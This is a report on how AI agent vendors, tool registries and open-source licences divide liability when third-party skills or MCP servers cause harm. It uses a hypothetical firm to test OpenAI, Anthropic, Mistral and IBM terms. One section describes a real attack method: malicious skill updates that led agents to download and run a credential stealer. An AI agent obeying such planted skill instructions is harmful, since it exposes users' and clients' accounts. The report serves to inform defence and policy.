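# Liability disclaimers and risk shifting in open AI tool ecosystems

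## Who supplies an agent's tools, and who can be made to pay

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by calling software, running code or acting in a user's accounts. Much of what it can do depends on tools, the add-ons through which it acts or gets information. Strangers write many of these tools and give them away through public catalogues called registries. The companies and volunteers who supply agents and tools have mostly tried to settle in advance who bears the loss when a tool causes harm, using contracts, licences and warnings that place it on the user or the tool's author. Statutes and court decisions in the United States and the European Union override some of these terms and reinforce others.

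A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads and follows. An accounting skill might explain how to match invoices to bank payments and include a script that does the matching. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. One server might let an agent read a company's calendar. Agent vendors, the companies that supply agents, also offer plugins and apps, which often bundle skills and MCP servers.

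Both formats began at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and a neutral body now governs both. Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it founded with Block and OpenAI under the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* reported more than 10,000 active public MCP servers at the time. Anthropic donated the Agent Skills format to the same foundation on 22 October 2026. Its *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) reports that more than 70 agent platforms, including ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, have adopted the format and that users have installed skills nearly 280 million times. Anthropic puts the number of published skills at 1 million, while the front page of one registry, Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory*, gives a higher all-time figure of 1,522,971.

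The gift covered the format's name, logo, GitHub organisation and web domain. Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies maintain the standard as individuals, and Angie Jones, in *Agent Skills* (2026), describes a technical steering committee drawn from several companies. The foundation looks after a file format, which does not make it a supplier of anyone's skill. The proposed roadmap includes security guidance for people who write and install skills.

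### From publication to update

An author publishes a skill by putting the folder in a public repository, usually on GitHub, the code-hosting site that Microsoft owns, and often nothing more is needed. Most registries use the repository's address as the skill's name, according to *Skills registry threat models* (2026), so whoever controls the GitHub account controls the skill. The author of an MCP server either uploads the program to a general store of code packages, such as npm, or runs it on their own machine and publishes the address.

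A tool's listing in a registry does not mean it has passed every check. The cloud company Vercel runs skills.sh, a large registry of skills. According to Vercel's *About skills.sh*, the site indexes every public skill that ships through its open-source installer and ranks the skills by number of installs. Partner firms audit the skills, and Vercel drops any that fail every partner's audit, so a skill can fail some audits and stay listed. Vercel also says it cannot guarantee the quality or security of every skill.

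The official MCP Registry holds descriptions of servers and pointers to their code, but not the code itself. Its maintainers check that a publisher controls the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name. They leave security scanning to the package stores and to the marketplaces that reuse the registry's data, according to the Model Context Protocol project's documentation. They can also remove a malicious entry after someone reports it, according to the project's September 2025 launch post. An official listing therefore gives some assurance about who published a server but very little about what the server does.

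Installing a skill from skills.sh takes one typed command. Vercel's *Documentation* encourages users to review a skill before installing it and to use their own judgment. The command may fetch much more than the skill's folder, because a skill can require software from several package stores. *Skills registry threat models* points out that the user has typically never read the list of that software. Some agents can search a registry and install a skill without involving the user.

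A skill then loads in stages. According to Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, the guide for users of Claude, the agent reads the name and description of every installed skill at startup, and reads the full instructions only when a task matches the description. If those instructions mention a script, the agent runs it and receives the output without the model reading the code. This saves money and time, but it also allows a script that neither the user nor the agent has read to run on a company's laptop. Anthropic advises using only skills that the user wrote or that came from Anthropic, and treating the addition of a skill like installing software. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* is a little more permissive, saying that users should thoroughly audit a skill from a less trusted source before using it.

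Updates weaken even a careful audit. For most skills, the version is whatever the repository contains when the user downloads it. *Skills registry threat models* reports that skills commonly update automatically at the next launch, and that the updater almost never requests consent again when the access a skill requires changes. A skill that needed no passwords in its first release can request the key to a company's cloud account in a minor update, and the software treats the user's original consent as covering it.

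Attackers have already used this gap. In July 2026 someone listed copies of genuine skills on skills.sh, left them clean for about six days while installs accumulated, and then added instructions that led agents to download and run a program for stealing credentials. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructed the sequence from the repository's history. Zenity sells security products and does not know how many people were affected, but the dated changes confirm the order of events. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity, but TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* relays Zenity's warning that users had to delete copies already on their machines themselves.

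### Why a tool can do more harm than a web page

A web browser treats every page as untrusted. It runs the page's code in a confined space, where the code cannot freely read the computer's files or see what another site is showing the user. A hostile page therefore has to exploit a flaw in the browser or trick the user into giving something away.

A tool on the user's own computer often starts without that barrier. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, a skill has the same network access as any other program on the machine. It also inherits whatever permissions the user has given the agent, which may include running commands, editing files and using the internet. The software company Red Hat warns that local MCP servers can execute any code, which raises the same problem. The agent is often logged in to the user's accounts, and Unit 42, the research arm of the security firm Palo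 Alto Networks, notes that a malicious skill can act through those sessions without exploiting any technical flaw. The request then looks to a bank or mail provider like the customer's own.

A skill also adds its instructions to the agent's own. These can remain in the agent's context after the skill has finished its job and may shape later, unrelated decisions. An agent that browses the web can also pick up hostile text from a page, but a user installs a skill so that the agent will follow its instructions.

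The harm a tool can do depends heavily on product design. Skills that a developer uses through Anthropic's API run in a sealed container with no network access, so a script written to steal passwords would have access to few of them and could not send them out directly. A remote MCP server runs on its author's machine and receives only what the agent sends, although it can send misleading text back. The same skill can be nearly harmless in one product and ruinous in another, and the agent vendor controls that design however its terms assign responsibility.

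### Four parties and an outsider

The tool author writes the code and decides what goes into each update. The registry operator decides what to list, how to rank it and when to take it down. The agent vendor decides which permissions a tool gets, whether it runs in a container and whether an update needs fresh consent. The user picks the tool, grants the access and usually owns most of what is at risk. One company can fill several of these roles. Vercel runs skills.sh and publishes some of the most popular skills there, while Anthropic supplies both an agent and skills for it.

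Anyone whose money or data the agent can reach, but who accepted no terms from the author, the registry or the vendor, is outside this chain. One example is a client whose records are stored on the user's laptop.

In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) places nearly all of the responsibility on the user. He argues from what he calls the Downstream Principle: whoever accepts a service is responsible for accepting it, because they could have refused. On this view, a user who agreed to use a service at their own risk is responsible for using it safely, and the provider is responsible only for serious bugs. This theory of who controls what doesn't bind any court, but it captures the reasoning behind many disclaimers. It is weakest where the user had no real chance to refuse, as with an update that installs itself overnight, and it offers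 little to the client, who was never asked to accept the service.

### An invented example: the ten-person firm

Suppose a firm of ten people installs a free skill from a public registry into a commercial agent. The skill carries the MIT licence, a short and permissive open-source licence. It works well until an update copies the firm's credentials, and the firm loses $60,000 from its bank account. A client whose records leak spends $25,000 as a result. The update also destroys an employee's private photos on the same laptop. The skill's author is anonymous and has $5,000.

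The quantifiable losses total $85,000, and the author's entire savings would cover less than 6% of that, even if someone could find the author. Lawyers call such a person judgment-proof, meaning that they can't pay the damages a court would award and so the prospect of damages does little to deter them. At least $80,000 of the losses must therefore stay with the victims or shift to the registry or the agent vendor.

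### Contract, tort and the clauses in between

To succeed in a contract claim, the claimant must show that the defendant agreed to do something and failed to do it. A tort claim rests on a duty that the law imposes whether or not the two sides had an agreement. The most common tort is negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. Strict liability makes a party pay for harm caused by a defect, without proof that anyone was careless.

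The three victims in the example start from quite different places.

| Loss | Who suffers it | Agreements that person has |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 from the bank account | The firm | The vendor's terms, the author's licence, and the registry's terms if the firm accepted any |
| $25,000 after the leak | The client | A contract with the firm only |
| Private photos | The employee | An employment contract with the firm only |

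Four legal devices do much to determine who pays for a loss. A warranty disclaimer is a clause saying that the supplier makes no promise about quality, safety or fitness, often in the words "as is". It removes the basis for a warranty claim, since there is no promise to breach. A liability cap allows the claim but limits what the winner can recover. Under a cap of $1,000, a firm that proves a loss of $60,000 collects $1,000. An indemnity is a promise to pay another party's losses or legal costs if someone makes a claim against that party. A safe harbour comes from statute, needs no agreement, and protects an intermediary, such as a registry, from liability for what others supply, sometimes on condition that it acts once it learns of the problem.

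Disclaimers and liability caps generally bind only the people who agreed to them. They can be very effective between the firm and the vendor, because vendors usually draft them to cover negligence as well as broken promises. They should not work against the client, who agreed to nothing with the vendor. But the client then has to win in tort, and courts in many American states and several European countries are slow to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses to someone who had no contract with the defendant. The employee lost files, not money, and faces a different problem because courts disagree on whether data count as property.

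The client would probably find it easier to sue the firm, particularly if their contract included a promise to keep the records confidential. The firm would then lose $85,000. If the client instead sued the vendor and won its $25,000, the vendor could recover that amount and its own legal costs from the firm, provided the firm had given it an indemnity broad enough to cover the claim.

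## What the agent vendors' terms say

An agent vendor signs one contract with the author of a tool and another with the person who uses the tool. The only agreement between the author and the user may be the tool's licence. Because the vendor drafts both of its contracts, it can use each one to shift the risk of a harmful tool away from itself.

OpenAI's documents give the fullest picture of the terms for both developers and users. The *App Developer Terms* (2025) bind anyone who builds an app, connector or action for ChatGPT, including one that works through an MCP server. They take effect when the developer creates the app, even if nobody else uses it. The *Service terms* (2026) add rules about apps and agents to the main contract that a consumer or business user has already accepted, and override that contract if the two conflict.

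Other vendors publish terms for listing a tool in their directories. Anthropic's Software Directory Terms cover MCP servers, skill folders, plugins and apps. Mistral AI's *Connectors terms* (2025) cover MCP servers that users can reach from its products, and IBM's *Agreement Terms* cover MCP servers in the catalogue for watsonx Orchestrate, its agent platform. All three bind only authors who submit a tool. Someone who posts a skill on GitHub and never applies for a listing is not bound by Anthropic's directory terms, even if thousands of people load the skill into Claude.

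### Two people, each "solely responsible"

Under OpenAI's App Developer Terms, an app's author is "solely responsible" for the app, including how it works, whether it is lawful, and its updates. Under section 7 of the Service Terms, the user is "solely responsible" for the actions they take using apps. Both statements can hold because each contract divides responsibility only between OpenAI and the person who agreed to it. The rule for GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that users build and share, makes this limit explicit with the words "as between you and OpenAI". Neither contract determines how the author and the user should split a loss.

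Section 14 of the Service Terms extends the user's responsibility from apps to the agent itself. It covers what OpenAI calls "dots and related agentic features". The user decides what access, authority and instructions to give these features, and is responsible for what they do and share "on your behalf". The user must also provide oversight suited to the task, including review of the agent's actions and messages.

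If an agent empties a firm's bank account, the firm could argue that the agent was not acting on its behalf. OpenAI could reply that the firm granted the access and failed to supervise. That reply is weakest when the damage comes from a script that not even the model read, because the firm would have had very little to review.

Anthropic's consumer terms make consumers responsible for all activity under their accounts. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, the same terms say that consumers use third-party services and integrations at their own risk. Mistral AI's listing terms make a connector's author solely responsible for the connector and for carrying out whatever the user asks of it.

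### What "as is" removes

OpenAI supplies its app feature and developer tools to app authors "as is". If a fault in ChatGPT makes an app misbehave, the author has no warranty, even though users may well blame the author. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the contract for individuals outside Europe, also provide ChatGPT itself "as is" and state that OpenAI is not responsible for third-party services.

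The Service Terms also include a warning, in capital letters, that users should not add or enable an app unless they know and trust the application behind it and have reviewed its terms and privacy policy. Unlike a disclaimer, this warning gives the vendor evidence that the user took a known risk.

Under the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement, OpenAI makes business customers one real promise, that the services will work as the documentation describes in all material respects. If the documentation described a permission prompt before an app could send email, and the prompt failed to appear, a business customer could sue for breach of that promise. But OpenAI gives no warranty about third-party services and accepts no responsibility for security failures that they cause. The promise therefore helps only a customer who can trace the loss to OpenAI's own software.

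Consumers in Europe get better terms. In its *Europe Terms of Use*, OpenAI commits to reasonable skill and care and to professional diligence. If it has been diligent, it accepts responsibility only for losses that its own breach caused or that were reasonably foreseeable when the contract began. The European terms also include the sentence disclaiming responsibility for third-party services.

Customers have the least protection when they use beta features. OpenAI's business agreement excludes all liability for these features, overriding any contrary terms in the contract. A vendor's promises about a connector feature may therefore apply only after the feature leaves beta.

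### Liability caps, and which one a business gets

A cap matters once a claimant has got past the disclaimers. The figures vary a great deal, even within one company.

| Contract | Most the vendor would owe |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, app authors | $100 |
| Mistral AI, connector authors | €100 |
| IBM, suppliers in its catalogue | $10,000, with the same cap for the supplier |
| Anthropic, directory authors | No figure |
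| OpenAI, individuals outside Europe | The larger of $100 and 12 months' payments for the service |
| ConductAtlas on Anthropic, consumers | The larger of $100 and six months' payments |
| OpenAI, consumers in Europe | No figure |
| OpenAI, businesses | Payments in the previous 12 months |
| ConductAtlas on Anthropic, businesses | Fees in the previous 12 months |

The liability cap is at most $100 for app authors and at least $100 for individuals. OpenAI's business contract does not use the $100 figure and instead caps liability at what the customer paid in the 12 months before the event. ConductAtlas's automated summary of the current agreement, in force since 1 January 2026, gives the same 12-month cap. Without a minimum, a firm one month into its contract has a cap of one month's fees, and a firm on a free trial has a cap of zero.

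The business cap does not apply to gross negligence, wilful misconduct, either side's indemnities or the customer's bills. Gross negligence is a serious departure from ordinary care and is much harder to prove than a mistake. ConductAtlas quotes the same four exceptions from OpenAI's Business Terms.

A separate clause bars claims for indirect loss, such as lost profits. That bar does not apply if OpenAI breaches its security commitments or either side breaches confidentiality, but the cap still applies. So a firm that proves OpenAI's own security failed can claim for more kinds of loss, but only up to the same cap. Anthropic's business terms, as ConductAtlas quotes them, explicitly exclude liability for lost revenue and lost data.

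Some businesses have no contract of their own with the vendor because their staff use individual accounts. Outside Europe, the individual liability cap applies to them. In Europe, they fall under an addendum on business use, which restores the $100-or-12-months cap, an indemnity, California law and the courts of San Francisco. A self-employed translator in Lyon therefore has much weaker rights when using ChatGPT to draft an invoice than when using it to plan a holiday.

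Most of the listing terms cap only one side's liability. OpenAI's $100 cap and Mistral's €100 cap limit what the vendor owes the author, but neither document limits what the author might owe the vendor. IBM is the exception, with a $10,000 cap that protects both parties equally.

### Indemnities in both directions

The author's potential liability comes mainly from the indemnity. OpenAI's App Developer Terms require an author to defend OpenAI and cover third-party claims, losses and legal fees "arising from or relating to" the app. Anthropic's indemnity covers any claims, damages or liabilities related to the software "or users' interactions with it". It applies even if the author did nothing wrong, so a user's serious misuse of a well-made tool could trigger it. Mistral AI's is narrower because the author pays only "to the extent" that the claim arises from the connector, so the author could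 argue that Mistral was partly at fault.

IBM asks suppliers for no indemnity, and its terms provide that neither party is responsible for third-party claims against the other. The catalogue's design helps explain this. Customers reach a listed MCP server with credentials they already have from its supplier, so IBM is dealing with firms that have their own customers and contracts. Those contracts must not impose any obligation or liability on IBM, which gives it much of the protection of an indemnity without requiring an open-ended promise from the supplier.

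These terms look unfavorable to volunteers. Someone who lists a free connector in ChatGPT earns nothing from it, can recover at most $100 from OpenAI, and must indemnify OpenAI without limit. In practice, OpenAI can collect only what the author owns. The indemnity protects only OpenAI, so a user who loses money because of a listed tool cannot claim under it.

Business users also give indemnities. OpenAI does not ask consumers for one, but a business on individual terms must cover third-party claims relating to its use of the service. Under the May 2025 business agreement, the customer covers claims related to use that breaks the agreement, to applications it builds, or to "Customer Content", meaning its inputs and outputs. A vendor can therefore hold two indemnities for one accident, one from the tool's author because the tool was faulty and one from the customer because its data leaked.

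Vendors do take on some intellectual property risk. OpenAI indemnifies its API and Enterprise customers against claims that their use of its output infringes a copyright or similar right, and the business agreement does not cap this indemnity. The output indemnity does not cover ordinary consumers, and its definition of Enterprise excludes ChatGPT Business, a plan that a ten-person firm might well buy. The business agreement does include a separate indemnity for claims that the service itself infringes. Anthropic made a similar offer to commercial customers from January 2024, covering their paid use of its services, according to Proskauer's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*.

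OpenAI's indemnity can exclude tools in two ways. One exclusion applies to content from a "Third Party Offering", which an earlier contract, OpenAI's *Business Terms*, defined as products, services or content that third parties offer through OpenAI's services. Another applies to output that the customer has used in combination with products from elsewhere, which could include a skill from an outside registry. The customer also loses cover if it ignores or switches off relevant safety features. The indemnity covers only infringement, so it would not help a client whose records had leaked.

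### A right to review, with no duty to monitor

OpenAI may review or test an app at any time and remove it for any reason, but it is "not obligated to monitor" apps. Anthropic's directory terms have almost the same clause and allow removal "without liability to you". A vendor needs the right to remove tools because an author could otherwise sue over a delisting. It disclaims a duty to monitor to guard against users who argue that once it starts checking tools, it must check them properly. Section 7 of OpenAI's Service Terms repeats this disclaimer in the user's contract and adds that OpenAI has not developed or verified third-party apps.

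Anthropic's Software Directory Policy sounds more reassuring. In it, Anthropic undertakes "both initial and ongoing reviews" of listed software to check that it meets standards for safety, security and compatibility. The two documents are consistent, since Anthropic can choose to carry out reviews it has no duty to perform. But a user who reads the policy will reasonably conclude that somebody is checking the software. How far a court would let the disclaimer defeat that expectation depends on the general law on such clauses.

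The vendors' rules for authors are often strict. Anthropic's policy forbids hidden or encoded instructions and tools that direct Claude to fetch new behavioural instructions from outside sources. It also requires authors to provide a way to report security flaws and to investigate those reports with reasonable care. OpenAI bans malware, and both companies bar tools that transfer money, though Anthropic allows exceptions with written permission. The skill in the example would have broken several of these rules if its author had submitted it. But only the vendor can enforce them. Mistral's and IBM's terms expressly deny outsiders any rights under the contract, so a user harmed by an author's breach of a listing rule cannot sue for breach of that rule.

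### Arbitration and the class-action waiver

OpenAI's contracts with app authors and with individuals outside Europe send most disputes to private arbitration. A single arbitrator decides, without a jury, and the award sets no precedent for later claims. People can opt out only by completing a form within 30 days of opening an account or of a change to the arbitration terms. Individual claims can still go to small claims court. Either side can also ask a court for an order to stop misuse of the service or infringement of intellectual property. This last exception is likely to be more useful to OpenAI than to its users.

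The class action waiver requires each person to claim alone, and its effect depends heavily on the liability cap. If a poisoned update hit 1,000 individuals who had each paid $300 over the year, a law firm might be interested in their combined claims, worth up to $300,000, but not in a single claim for $300.

OpenAI's terms soften this a little. When 25 or more people bring similar claims through the same lawyers within 90 days, the arbitration provider groups them into batches of up to 50, each with one arbitrator and one set of fees. The 1,000 users would need 20 batches, and different arbitrators could reach different results on the same facts.

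OpenAI's business agreement requires arbitration too, while its European consumer terms leave disputes to the user's local courts. Mistral's terms send disputes with authors to the courts of Paris, or of Santa Clara County, California, if the author is in the United States. IBM chooses New York law and gives each side two years to sue. Anthropic's directory terms have no arbitration clause or liability cap, which leaves fewer written obstacles for an author suing Anthropic, but they also contain few promises the author could sue over.

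The client in the example, having accepted no terms, could still go to court.

### How typical these contracts are

Two studies from 2026 suggest that the pattern on the user's side is widespread. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared 14 documents from nine providers of AI coding tools, as they stood on 12 February. Two researchers read them independently and coded each relevant clause under ownership, responsibility and liability, data governance, or delegation, then discussed unclear cases until they agreed. Terms that recur across the documents give users the rights in the tool's output and make them responsible for whether it is correct and lawful.

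The providers differed more over indemnities. Replit, a coding platform, requires users to cover any loss it incurs from their use of the platform, while the maker of the code editor Cursor limits the indemnity to unauthorised use, breaches of law or of other people's rights, and content that users submit. Treude also observes that the documents treat whatever an agent does as an extension of the user's intent, however little the user supervised it. That approach made sense for software that suggested the next line of code, but it is harder to defend for an agent that plans and carries out a long series of changes. The product's interface also rarely reminds users of the duties they have accepted.

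The study is a short paper meant to set out a research agenda, and it does not offer legal interpretation. The collection's only document for Amazon's CodeWhisperer is a 2023 service level agreement, which is weak support for a claim about all nine providers.

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) studied the consumer terms of six chat services (ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral's Le Chat) from the position of an EU resident. The researchers used a list of 59 questions and copies of 21 documents from 6 November 2025. Four annotators worked in six pairs, one for each service. Paired annotators disagreed 86 times, on roughly a quarter of the answers, and an adjudicator settled each case with them. In about two-thirds of these cases, one annotator had recorded something the other had not, which suggests that the terms are hard to read even with a checklist.

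All six services disclaimed any assurance of quality for both free and paid accounts. All six made users solely responsible for outputs, and none accepted liability for them. Pandit and colleagues also report that every service except Google's used the words "as is". This does not fit well with OpenAI's European terms, in which OpenAI promises reasonable skill and care and makes no such general disclaimer. However, the Service Terms, which form part of the European contract, offer beta features "as is", and the annotators may have counted that.

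The study left out business contracts, and three of the six providers changed their terms or policies soon after it closed. Neither study covered listing terms for tool authors, so there is no comparable survey of those terms.

### The vendors' case

Vendors have good reasons for some of this. They cannot inspect every tool, and a review doesn't show that later updates are safe, especially for a remote MCP server, whose code can change without the vendor knowing. The tool's author usually knows far more about it than the vendor does. If vendors were liable for every third-party tool, they might admit only those from large companies, and volunteer developers would lose most of their users.

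The argument from price is that low fees reflect the small risk the vendor accepts. If, hypothetically, one firm in a thousand lost $85,000 to a bad tool each year, covering those losses in full would cost an average of $85 per firm, which would add less than 3% to a $3,000 annual fee. The harder problem is that many firms can suffer losses at once. If one malicious update caused the same loss at 2,000 firms in a day, the total would be $170 million. A vendor can reasonably refuse to carry that risk without a limit, particularly for users who pay nothing.

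This justifies a cap but not any particular figure, and customers who accept standard terms online cannot pay a little more for a higher cap. Paying does raise the cap for individuals, though Pandit and colleagues found the same disclaimers on free and paid accounts. OpenAI's uncapped copyright indemnity shows that a vendor will accept open-ended risk for some customers when the risk comes from its own product. The vendors' case is strongest for flaws hidden in an author's code. It is much weaker when the loss depended on something the vendor controls, such as which permissions a tool receives or whether an update needs new consent.

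### What the ten-person firm could recover

Assume that the firm in the example pays its agent vendor $25 per person per month, or $3,000 a year, and that the vendor uses terms like OpenAI's. The firm has lost $60,000 from its bank account, and its total loss will be $85,000 once it compensates its client. As written, the terms would produce these results.

| Situation | Most the firm could recover from the vendor |
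|---|---|
| Business contract, only the skill was at fault | $0 |
| Business contract, the vendor also broke a promise | $3,000 |
| Business contract, the vendor was grossly negligent | $85,000, with no cap |
| Business contract, the loss arose from a beta feature | $0 |
| One employee's individual account, paid for a year | $300 |
| One employee's free individual account | $100 |

The $0 in the top row is the most likely result, because the skill came from a public registry and the business agreement disclaims responsibility for security failures in services that are not OpenAI's. To recover $3,000, the firm would have to find a fault in the vendor's own product, such as a missing permission prompt. That amount is 3.5% of the firm's loss, before subtracting the cost of arbitration. The amounts in the two bottom rows also depend on some fault by the vendor.

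The firm could end up worse off if its client sued the vendor instead. If the client won its $25,000 and the vendor spent $15,000 on lawyers, the vendor would seek to recover both amounts under the firm's indemnity. The indemnity in the individual terms is broad enough to cover nearly any claim that relates to the firm's use of the agent. Under the business contract, the vendor would have to show that the claim related to Customer Content. That is plausible if the firm had given the client's records to the agent, but doubtful if the skill copied them from the disk.

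If the indemnity applied under the business contract, the firm would owe the vendor $40,000, because the cap does not limit indemnities. With the stolen $60,000, its losses would total $100,000, or $97,000 if it also won the full $3,000 from the vendor. That is $12,000 more than if the client had sued the firm directly and the vendor had paid nothing.

The author never submitted the skill to the vendor's directory, so the author would owe the vendor nothing under these contracts. If the author had listed it there, the vendor would have had an indemnity worth at most the author's $5,000, and no clause would have required the vendor to pass any of that money to the firm.

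## Open-source licences and community warnings

The licence in the skill's folder is the only document that connects the firm to the skill's author. Free tools usually carry a standard open-source licence that lawyers drafted long before agents existed. These licences grant nearly every right in the software without any warranty.

*The MIT License*, as published by the Open Source Initiative, lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the software if every copy includes the copyright and permission notices. The author supplies the software "as is" and accepts no liability, "whether in an action of contract, tort or otherwise".

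As the licensing lawyer Mitchell explains in *The MIT License, Line by Line* (2016), the warranty disclaimer removes promises that American law would otherwise imply. Nearly every state has enacted a version of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on commercial transactions. Its default rules for sales of goods include a promise of merchantability, meaning roughly average quality and fitness for ordinary use. A seller who knows that the buyer is relying on them for a particular purpose also promises that the goods will suit it. The liability clause caps liability in lawsuits at zero. It mentions tort because courts sometimes read clauses that omit the word as blocking only contract claims.

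Apache 2.0, a longer licence from 2004, splits the same protections between two sections. Under section 7, users are "solely responsible" for deciding whether the software is appropriate and take on the risks of using it. Section 8 protects the project's owner and everyone who contributed code from liability for negligence, lost business and computer failure, even if they had been warned that such damage was possible.

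Both Apache sections make an exception where "applicable law" requires it, and section 8 gives deliberate and grossly negligent acts as examples. The MIT licence has no such exception. Its words "in no event" would cover an author who planted credential-stealing code on purpose as well as one who made a mistake, although a court may well refuse to enforce the clause that far. The difference matters to the ten-person firm, which was robbed through an MIT-licensed skill.

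### Why volunteers disclaim

Giving software away does not by itself protect the giver from liability. Mitchell points out that people are not presumed to have given up their right to sue just because they paid nothing. A volunteer might still escape the implied warranties, because the warranty of merchantability applies only to merchants, meaning people who deal in that kind of product, and lawyers still disagree about whether software counts as goods and whether a public licence is a contract.

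Negligence is the greater threat to a volunteer, because a negligence claim needs no contract and the potential liability grows with the number of users. Suppose a free skill has 10,000 users, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of losing $60,000 through the author's carelessness. The author's expected liability is $600 a year. A company could recover that through its prices, but a volunteer who charges nothing would probably stop publishing.

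That argument is much weaker for a company. A software firm that gives away skills to win customers for a paid service uses the same MIT text as a student and gets the same protection. EU law tries to distinguish the two, with exemptions for free software supplied outside a commercial activity.

### A chain of disclaimers

Suppose the firm's invoice skill needs a package that reads spreadsheets, which needs another package that unpacks compressed files. A different volunteer wrote each of the three. Under the usual open-source model, as Mitchell describes it, everyone who gets a copy receives a licence directly from the copyright owner. The firm therefore has three licences, each capping liability at zero. If a flaw in the unpacking package ruins the skill, the skill's author cannot recover anything from the package's author either.

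MIT's liability clause protects "authors or copyright holders", and Apache's protects contributors. A company that only resells the code is none of these, so it needs its own terms to limit its liability.

Section 9 of Apache 2.0 allows anyone who redistributes the software to offer a warranty or support and charge for it. They can do so only on their own behalf, and they must indemnify the other contributors against claims that result from that warranty or support.

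Suppose a consultancy sells the firm the whole bundle under Apache 2.0 and promises to cover up to $50,000 in losses if the bundle leaks credentials. The unpacking package then causes the $60,000 loss. The consultancy owes $50,000 and the firm bears the other $10,000. The consultancy cannot recover its share from the upstream developers. If the firm also sued the package's author, arguing that the consultancy's promise bound the author, the consultancy would have to cover the author's costs.

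This arrangement is sensible because the loss falls on a business that agreed to carry it, set a price and had a reason to inspect the code. But the firm in the example had no such seller. It got its skill for free, and the only company it paid, the agent vendor, made promises only about its own software.

An author's protection also depends on whether the disclaimer reaches the user. MIT's notice condition exists partly to make sure it does, and Apache requires anyone who passes on a copy to include the licence. Mitchell wrote in 2016 that compliance with notice conditions was "breaking down", especially among web developers. If someone copies a skill to another registry and drops the licence file, the author can claim copyright infringement but will struggle to show that the next user accepted the disclaimer.

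According to ClawHub's *Skill format*, every skill published on ClawHub, the registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, carries the MIT-0 licence, and authors cannot substitute another. MIT-0, which the Open Source Initiative lists as the *MIT No Attribution License*, has the same disclaimer as the MIT licence but does not require anyone to pass it on. Anyone can therefore lawfully republish a ClawHub skill with no licence text. This makes reuse easier but is slightly worse for the author, because the disclaimer may not reach later users.

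ClawHub also bans paid skills and revenue sharing, so authors cannot sell a version of a skill with stronger guarantees through the registry. A skill may still connect to a paid outside service.

### A skill with no licence

Without a licence, ordinary copyright rules apply, and others have no general permission to copy, change or redistribute the work. The firm could probably argue that an author who posts a skill for download has implicitly permitted others to run it. A company that bundled the skill into its own product would have a much weaker argument.

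An author who forgets the licence file gives users fewer rights and keeps more of the risk, probably without intending either. Without the licence's disclaimer, any implied warranties and the law of negligence apply in full.

Many skills are little more than a page of instructions, which raises the question of whether they need licences at all. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at Red Hat, thinks they generally do. In *Licensing AI Agent Skills*, a reply on the Open Source Initiative's mailing list, Fontana (2026) considers at least some skills likely to qualify for copyright. Moming Duan, who had raised the question, cited the US Copyright Office as having concluded that prompts do not qualify. Fontana answers that the Office was discussing the output of AI systems, and that a sufficiently creative prompt may well be protected. He considers ordinary open-source licences suitable for skills, and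 is starting to favour using them even where copyright is doubtful.

In the Copyright Office's view, a prompt alone doesn't give its writer copyright in what the AI produces, so a skill that an agent wrote from a one-line request may have no copyright owner. Users would need no permission to copy it, so the licence would give them nothing in return for accepting its disclaimer. The disclaimer would have to work as a contract or as a warning instead.

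### Licence, contract or warning

A licence is permission to do something that the owner could otherwise sue over. It can come with conditions, but the person receiving it need not promise anything, whereas a contract needs agreement on both sides. A bare warning, such as "use only trusted sources", gives no permission and requires no agreement.

Some tool authors try to bind users by contract. Tesseract Labs' *Terms of Use and Service Agreement* (2025), for an MCP tool named McpTix, treats anyone who accesses, forks, clones, downloads or installs the software as having read and accepted the terms. This assumes a lot about a person who typed one command, and even more if an agent typed it. If the contract is binding, the author can impose duties that a simple licence does not, such as an indemnity.

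A warning cannot waive a claim, but it can help or hurt the publisher in a negligence case. It is evidence of reasonable care, because the publisher told users about a danger they might not have known of. It is also evidence that the publisher knew about the danger, which can weaken its defence if a cheap fix was available. A user who ignored a clear warning may be found careless. If a court put 40% of the blame on the user, a $60,000 award would fall to $36,000 in most American states, and to nothing in the few that bar any claimant who was partly at fault.

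A warning helps more when it is specific. On ClawHub's page for a skill that publishes other skills, one note advises users to proceed only if they trust the agent to read and write files in their skill and notes folders, which is advice a user can act on. A slogan further down tells people to review code before they run it, which is of little use to an accountant who cannot read code. "Use only trusted sources" is similarly unhelpful because it gives no method for deciding whom to trust.

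### The official MCP Registry

In the Model Context Protocol's *Terms of Service* (2025), which took effect on 2 September 2025, the maintainers provide the registry "as is" and do not guarantee the safety of the servers in it. They say they are "not responsible for any MCP servers" and strongly recommend that users evaluate each one before using it. Server authors promise not to share malware, even for research.

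These terms are much less demanding than the agent vendors' contracts, with no indemnity, arbitration clause or dollar cap. California law governs them, but they do not identify the company or foundation behind "we", so a claimant would first have to work out whom to sue. Many end users will never have seen the terms, because they find servers through a marketplace that reuses the registry's data. Authors dedicate their listing data to the public domain, so anyone can republish a listing without the terms.

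*The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* asks users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that do not work, but not servers with bugs or security vulnerabilities. They usually remove an entry by marking it as deleted while leaving its data available, and each marketplace then decides whether to drop the entry from its own list. The Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions* advises users to report a malicious server first to the store that holds its code, and then to open an issue with the registry.

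Leaving closer checks to code stores and marketplaces creates another chain of disclaimers, this time covering screening rather than warranties. This can work if someone in the chain does the checks, but the registry's terms do not require anyone to do so.

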